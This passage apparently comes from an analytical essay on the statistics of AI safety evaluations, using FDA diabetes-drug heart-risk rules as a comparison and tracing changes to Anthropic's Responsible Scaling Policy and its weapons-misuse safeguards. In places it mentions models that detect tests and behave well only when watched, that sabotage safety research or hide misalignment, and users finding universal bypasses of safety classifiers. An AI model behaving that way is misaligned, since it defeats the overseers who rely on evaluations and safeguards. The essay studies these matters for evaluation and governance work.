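AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1%, Λ for 520 trials with no failures is about 0.073, so an acceptable model is about 14 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce that result. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and an acceptable model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce it, because even an unsafe model usually completes 520 prompts without a failure.

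The evaluators also need the prior odds, O₀, which are the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Multiplying them by Λ gives the odds after it. The last ingredient is the loss ratio, L, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If L is 100, releasing the model has a lower expected cost than delaying it only when the model is at least 100 times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe. In general, the odds after the test must be no higher than 1/L, so a clean result justifies release only if Λ is no higher than a threshold τ:

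τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Rudner argued that the seriousness of a mistake determines how strong the evidence must be, and this rule quantifies that relationship. With L at 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. If an unsafe model would fail fairly often, a modest test with no failures gives real reassurance, and a test with one failure still can. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, however, a single failure favours the unsafe rate, and does so more strongly than a clean result would have favoured the lower one.

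### The tolerance implied by a sample size

The same rule can be used in reverse to infer how a company weighs an unsafe release against a needless delay. A company that starts from even odds and releases a model after 520 clean trials is acting as if an unsafe release were at most 14 times as bad as a needless delay, provided that it considers a rate of 1% unsafe. If it considers 0.1% unsafe, it is acting as if the release were at most 1.3 times as bad. Few people would say that releasing a model that helps build weapons is only slightly worse than a late launch. The company may not have made that judgement deliberately, because the sample size may simply be the number of prompts in the benchmark.

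The figure of 14 depends on Kaur's assumption that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one. Kaur uses a halving because it is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports. A halving is hard to detect, and it also fits poorly with a loss ratio of 100, since the unsafe model would cause only twice as many failures as the acceptable one. The table gives the highest loss ratio at which 520 trials without a failure justify release when the odds before testing are even, for a halving and for two differences that are easier to detect.

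| Unsafe failure rate | Acceptable model fails half as often | Acceptable model fails a tenth as often | Acceptable model never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 111 | 186 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At a rate of 1%, the choice of comparison changes the implied loss ratio by a factor of 13, so an evaluator could make the same test look lax or strict. At 0.1% the choice hardly matters, because no comparison raises the ratio above 1.7.

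Prior odds also complicate the inference, because the sample size reveals only the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds. At the 1% rate, a company that gave its model a 90% chance of being acceptable before the test could release it after 520 clean trials with a loss ratio of up to about 124. It could say that it ran a small test because it was confident in the model, not because it was indifferent to harm. But at 0.1%, a company that put the loss ratio at 100 would need prior odds of about 60 to 1 in the model's favor, even with the easiest comparison in the table. Nearly all of the assurance would then come from what the company already believed rather than from the test.

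Outsiders can seldom make this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents that AI companies published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in companies' claims that outside testers found no dangerous increase in what a model lets people do. Companies almost never publish the testing protocol behind such a claim or their reason for choosing the threshold.

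### Repeated prompts and unrepresentative tests

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent. But benchmark writers often reword a few templates many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 clean trials are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153, and the loss ratio they imply at the 1% rate would fall from 14 to about 2. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but any agreement within families makes a clean result less informative.

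Companies also have to decide what counts as a trial. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, which could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful.

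Even thousands of independent trials show little about real use if the test prompts differ from those people send. A model that refuses every harmful request in English but helps with the same requests in a rarer language will pass an English test of any length. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

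A model that can detect tests could also make the count unreliable. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of an evaluation, all 300 refusals have one cause, much as a single fault can disable both of a nuclear plant's backup generators.

Finally, evaluators may overlook failures. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), testers gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases. Without any to test the automatic grader on, it was hard to tune, so people reviewed the transcripts instead. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 1% to 2% after 300 apparently clean trials.

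### Claims that a capability is absent

A company that says its model cannot carry out some dangerous task also has to rely on a limited number of tests. Long hacking tests take hours, so evaluators may run only ten or twenty attempts. If a model fails in all 20 attempts to take over a network, the evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would succeed less than 14% of the time. After ten failed attempts, the bound is 26%. At a success rate near either bound, a criminal who can try repeatedly would probably succeed eventually.

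*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presents a statistical test for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators first name a success rate that would be dangerous, then ask whether the model succeeded rarely enough to conclude that its true rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered for the policy claims made with them, meaning that the evaluators had run too few trials to have a good chance of establishing what the reports claimed, even if it was true. The models may well have lacked the capabilities.

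Evaluators can also check the evidence after each trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, which makes it easier to demand high confidence. Someone must still choose which rate counts as dangerous and what confidence level to require before testing begins.

Testing for several capabilities at once requires more evidence on each. Suppose a model is exactly at a 1% limit for ten different capabilities, and evaluators test each one at 95% confidence. If the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that they will wrongly clear the model on at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten tests, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed for each from 299 to 528. A company that tests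 more capabilities without such a correction looks more thorough, but accepts a larger chance of wrongly clearing the model on at least one.

### A published standard: heart risk from diabetes drugs

After a dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published both the excess risk it wanted companies to rule out and the confidence it required. Turner (2020), in *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry*, recounts that a 2007 analysis of earlier trials estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%, although the data fitted any increase from 3% to 98%. Many researchers, including Turner, criticised the analysis's methods. The FDA kept the drug on sale but asked for better evidence about new ones. According to FDA (2018), most members of an advisory committee thought in 2008 that companies should rule out a risk ratio somewhere between 1.2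 and 1.4. The risk ratio is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the new drug, divided by the rate in a comparison group.

FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. Before approval, a company had to show that it was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. Patients could thus get a useful drug once the company had ruled out an 80% increase in risk, even if it had not yet ruled out a 30% increase. The guidance added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

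The precision of such a trial depends mainly on how many heart attacks and other events occur in it. With two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

upper bound ≈ observed ratio × exp(3.92 / √events)

SUSTAIN-6, a trial designed to test against the 1.8 limit, was planned for at least 122 events. TECOS, which was judged against the 1.3 limit, was planned for about 611 events over six years, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. The stricter limit required about five times as many events, as the formula predicts.

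The FDA's choice of confidence level also mattered. A hypothetical drug with an observed ratio of 1.35 after 122 events would fail with a 95% interval, whose upper end is about 1.9, but pass with an 80% interval, whose upper end is about 1.7 and under the limit. A company could not exploit this difference because the FDA had published the 95% requirement together with the limit.

Companies began to collect far more data. The original applications for three drugs, saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, had included only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events by the FDA's count. Later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. None of the trials completed under the guidance found an increased risk of the heart attacks and strokes they were meant to detect, and some found a reduced risk. The FDA became much less worried about rosiglitazone, and in 2013 it lifted its restrictions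 on prescribing the drug.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether to keep the standard. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of 10 to 9 that companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even without warning signs. The members had seen the same trials but did not reach a consensus on 1.8 or 1.3, and many preferred a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would require about twice as many events as 1.8, by the formula above.

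The agency withdrew both limits in March 2020. FDA's draft replacement guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the new drug, with 1,500 patients who took it for at least a year and 500 who took it for two. The draft doesn't set a risk ratio that every drug must stay below, so readers have to work out the tolerated risk from the sample size, as with an AI benchmark.

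Suppose trials cover 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 in a comparison group, and the drug has no effect on the heart. If 2.5% of patients have a heart attack or similar event each year, as TECOS's planners assumed for their high-risk patients, the trials will record about 200 events and rule out a risk ratio above 1.32. If the patients are healthier and only 0.5% have an event each year, the trials will record about 40 events and rule out only a ratio above 1.86. The same amount of testing can therefore come close to meeting the old limit of 1.3 or fail to meet even the old limit of 1.8. In the draft, the FDA narrows this range by asking for at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease, and it can still ask for a minimum number of events where it has a particular concern.

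Kaur's rule suggests a reason to relax the standard. After a decade of trials without a harmful drug, the prior odds that the next one is harmful are lower, so a regulator with the same loss ratio needs less new evidence. The argument is weaker for a drug that works in a new way, and most of the advisers thought the FDA should judge each drug individually. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether the good record of earlier models should count in favour of a new one.

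### Catastrophes too rare to count

A serious objection to everything above is that the worst AI failures may be far too rare to count in tests, unlike heart attacks in a trial of diabetes patients. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a failure with a probability of one in a billion could happen many times. Ruling out a rate higher than one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, those tests would cost $30 billion.

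Kaur puts the limit of testing at a much higher failure rate, by assuming that nobody will run more than 100,000 independent trials. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, counting failures then cannot certify a model against failures rarer than about 1 in 11,000. The limit on trials is partly a choice about money. At $10 a run, 100,000 trials would cost only $1 million. Finding 100,000 realistic, distinct test cases may be harder than paying to run them.

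Kaur recommends that evaluators who suspect a harm is below the line should say that clean tests cannot certify its absence, and name the other evidence they rely on. One option is a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in only 10%, each failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, and three independent failed campaigns would be enough for a loss ratio of 100. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To estimate the real ones, a company would have to try the attackers on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Companies often have a model they know is unsafe, but they almost never report how often their testers break it. It is harder to be sure that a model is acceptable.

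Researchers can also estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer samples through *importance sampling*, in which they alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model produces a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each such answer, the original's failure rate is about one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often models give rare harmful answers, with far less sampling. But if the original can fail in a way that the altered model seldom does, the estimate may be badly wrong.

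*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how likely each of a modest set of queries is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the worst of them to the much larger number of queries a model will receive after release. The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. That is plausible for accidents in ordinary use, but less so for attackers, who look for requests that nobody has tried.

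Some arguments for safety need no trials. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data make it clear that it could not process audio. Developers can seldom be as certain about whether a modern model could help with a cyberattack. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they should not be the main way of ensuring its safety.

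A regulator who relies on these other kinds of evidence has to decide how much each is worth. Kaur proposes calculating the most confidence that any one source could contribute, so that a company could not claim more than its evidence supports. But Kaur is unsure whether this would work for real safety arguments, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning. A legislature could specify a loss ratio and a confidence level for a count of failures, but would find it much harder to specify in advance how far an expert's argument about a model's design should reduce the number of trials.

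## Margins for uncertainty in Anthropic's safety policy

When tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, its developer still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Since September 2023, Anthropic has published its rules for such cases in a voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first such framework, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and logged the changes, so outsiders can follow how its treatment of uncertainty has changed.

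### The sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for any model that reached certain capability thresholds, and a pause if those safeguards were not ready. Because models improve between one round of tests and the next, the policy also included a safety margin. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records this as a "6× buffer" between a current model and a threshold. The buffer is measured in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If a company triples its computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold.

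Anthropic uses that ninefold increase as an example of a normal year's progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the same buffer would last about five months, giving less warning.

The first version also required evaluators to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and to test every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one domain, its staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They could not predict a buffer with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

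Version 2, published the same month, dropped the sixfold figure and the 1% rule. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. They had to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. Anthropic explained that the earlier three-month interval had led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. Anthropic would now argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds instead of using a numerical buffer.

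These reasons were sensible, since a buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection, but outsiders could check the number. Because Anthropic had stated a specific buffer, it could report in 2024 that it had missed it. It would be much harder to show that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic also decided not to have its board approve specific tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often, and this left more of the judgement to the people who run the tests.

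### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply the new rule to Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic explained at the time that a model needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it had reached this threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was sufficiently far below it.

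Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold for ASL-3 protections. The evidence did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied the protections as a precaution. It said it might remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold.

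Anthropic had reasons for this decision besides the rule. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already planned to give its next leading model these protections even if it had not shown that they were necessary, partly to gain practice in running them.

A company whose rule was to act only once someone had shown the danger could have read the same evidence and released Opus 4 without the extra protections. A hypothetical uplift trial shows why the rule matters. One group of volunteers attempts a task using only the internet, while another group also uses the model, and the policy requires stricter protections if the model at least doubles people's average score. With ten people in each group, the averages are 20% and 36%, a ratio of 1.8. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.9 to 3.7,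 so the model might not help at all, or it might more than triple people's scores.

The true ratio could easily be above or below two. A company that must act unless it can rule out danger therefore applies the protections, while a company that must act only once it has shown danger does not. They decide differently even though they use the same threshold and confidence level and have both read the trial correctly.

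The burden of proof also affects how much testing companies want to do. If the model really raised scores by a factor of only 1.5, a company would need about 67 people in each group for an even chance of ruling out a doubling. If a company must rule out a doubling to avoid the protections, it has a reason to pay for the larger trial, much as pesticide makers have a reason to pay for data on children. If the protections apply only when a trial proves the risk, a small trial suits the company better because it will seldom prove anything.

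When the loss ratio is high, it makes sense to act unless danger is ruled out. This was practical for Opus 4, since Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The rule is much harder to follow when the next safeguards may be more than any single company can implement, because every unresolved doubt could then stop development.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

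### The end of the commitment to pause

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In its explanation of version 3, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

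Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3 drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model was previously a commitment at higher capability levels and is now one of the recommendations.

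*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also changed the burden of proof. A model now crosses the threshold for automating AI research only when Anthropic determines that it has that ability, whereas unresolved doubt was enough under the rule applied to Opus 4. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, so the change mainly affects more capable models.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

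Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels of safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Defining them that way would have been a clear case of leakage. Anthropic instead changed the promise itself, which at least made the loosening visible.

Version 3 relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the threats, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's own staff use. The chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether each assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public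 version of the report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also determine that a report omits too much. Since April the trust has been able to request a review in other cases.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument about their own models, it must match or exceed their precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. Without good evidence about competitors,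 neither commitment clearly requires a delay.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather negative about the new policy. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a report admitting that the risk is too high would attract less attention than a pause. They objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

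Williams and Freund also pointed out that the old commitment had never been unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a footnote in version 2 widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers had still taken the commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. They preferred an honest statement of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new reports.

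Anthropic still paused after dropping the commitment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. The policy lets Anthropic pause at any time, but it specifies when a pause is compulsory only for the two situations involving competitors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The November pause shows that Anthropic was willing. Earlier versions of the policy came closer to requiring a pause, although only Anthropic could enforce them.

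### A threshold at twice the normal pace

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The most important changes were to the threshold for automating AI research, which is meant to detect when AI begins to improve itself dramatically. In February Anthropic had defined the threshold as the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, either of two conditions could meet it. One was that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other was that progress, plausibly because of automation, was running at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest rate it had seen over an extended period without such help.

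The July version also established that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic's reason was that there would be less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research without triggering the second test.

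In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. If effective compute increases ninefold in a normal year, a factor of two means an 81-fold increase and a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

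Experts disagreed about whether the figures meant that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Under the rule applied to Opus 4, this disagreement would have triggered the safeguards, because nobody could show that Anthropic was far enough below the threshold. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

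On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's future progress and the safety report was about one model.

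Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The practical consequences were also unclear, since Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy at this threshold calls for extensive monitoring of its own AI development, ambitious security research and reports subject to outside review. Version 2 of the policy would already have required Anthropic, at a lower threshold for automating research, to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

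### Measuring added risk against rivals and earlier models

Version 3 also allows Anthropic to justify a release partly by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other AI systems already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can already use an equally capable rival that has no safeguards.

This reasoning causes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose two companies each have a model that would by itself raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can argue that its model adds no risk because the other's is available. Both calculations are correct, but together the two models have added two percentage points. If a legislature had allowed an increase of one point, the total increase would be twice the limit, even though neither company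 exceeded it by its own calculation.

Comparisons with a company's earlier models can have a similar effect over time. If each new model may be up to 20% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about six. Measuring the 20% limit from the first model instead would cap the total increase at 20%.

Anthropic's 2026 safety reports compare the risk of new models with that of earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. It then rated Claude Opus 5 as very low risk too, partly because it had given the more capable Claude Fable 5 that rating and saw no new concerning traits in Opus 5. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.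 A reader who saw only the words "very low" would not know that the risk had risen, though these comparisons don't show that the total risk had become unacceptable. Any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 would also probably carry over to Opus 5.

The policy partly guards against this drift. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

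Anthropic has also suggested a fixed baseline for one threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a new model cannot look harmless just because it adds little to what other recent models can do.

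### What a rating of "low" commits Anthropic to

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in early summer. It had already raised the rating by the time it released Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. The rating therefore reflects uncertainty as well as a best guess, as the mean does in a nuclear risk assessment, but outsiders cannot recalculate Anthropic's rating.

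Readers can't tell from the word "low" whether the risk is within anyone's tolerance. One person might call a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe low, while another might reserve the word for 1 in 100,000. The US nuclear commissioners also began with vague language, but they attached a numerical limit to it.

Vague terms become harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. In its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment running through all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing, and "somewhat likely" that the catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. A reader who took these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance of unmitigated harm at 0.3%, while one who took them to mean 10% and 55% would put it at 4.5%, which is 15 times as high.

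Anthropic supports the first of these claims with four others, which it rates "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models in question and tests of their behaviour. Four separate reasons to think something unlikely can together justify calling it "very unlikely", but only if they do not share a weakness. For example, if a model could hide its intentions from every test Anthropic has used, both the model's test results and the good record of earlier models would be less reassuring.

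Outside reviewers can test the reasoning behind a rating, as METR staff did for the misalignment part of the August report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. Reviewers can dispute a claim or find missing evidence, but without a number or a limit they cannot show that a risk rated "low" exceeds what Anthropic said it would accept.

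Version 3.4 does not require any new safeguard or approval when the risk rating rises from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the same model both ratings. Its summary described the alignment risk as low, while a later section described it as very low. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026.

Once Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it must keep its practices in line with them or report the changes. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This makes it harder for the company to weaken its safeguards unnoticed, but it does not set a level of risk at which Anthropic would have to withhold a more capable model.

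## How strong safeguards must be before release

Suppose 1,000 people capable of misusing a dangerous model try to do so in a year. Safeguards that stop 99% of them let 10 through, and safeguards that stop 99.9% let 1 through. If each person who gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the weaker safeguards leave a yearly risk of about 1% and the stronger ones about 0.1%. A company could call either set "robust", so its engineers could not tell from that word which to build.

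In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how strong its safeguards needed to be when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It explained its decision in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

### What Anthropic took its standard to require

Anthropic's policy called for measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that this standard had several reasonable interpretations. It decided it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It set no numerical target because there are no solid statistics on how often AI would help people do this or how much harm would follow.

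Anthropic also considered stricter interpretations, under which it would have had to guard against unlikely routes as well, or stop every attempt along the likely ones. It rejected them partly because its policy called for "proportional" measures, and the burden of extreme restrictions could outweigh their benefits. No known safeguard stops every attempt, so the strictest interpretation would have prevented Opus 4's release, which Anthropic's interpretation of the same sentence allowed.

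Anthropic chose the phrase "significant obstacles" because, when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal bypass, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic saw this as by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse and wanted to end it. The standard rules out safeguards that anyone could defeat after an internet search, but safeguards that let 10 people through and safeguards that let 1 through could both pass.

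Anthropic also assumed that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a weapon. Its safeguards therefore mainly target universal bypasses. Anthropic did not try to stop bypasses that work only on particular questions, or to keep people from learning single, commonly available facts.

The risk that remains when safeguards block 99% of harmful questions depends on how much help an attacker needs. If each question had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who needed 30 answers and had one try at each would have practically no chance of getting them all. Someone who needed only one answer and could try 100 times would succeed about 63% of the time, or about 10% of the time if the safeguards blocked 99.9% of questions. With a universal bypass, the questions are no longer independent, and all 30 answers may get through. A block rate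 per question is therefore of little use for estimating risk until someone decides how much help an attacker needs.

### The evidence for the safeguards

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and the model's answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones. Anthropic added slower monitoring, a bounty for reporting universal bypasses, and contractors who watched public forums and black markets.

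Anthropic publicly challenged people to get past an earlier version of the classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 testers got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four obtained all eight answers. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. In a study before the challenge, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal bypass that gave answers about as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

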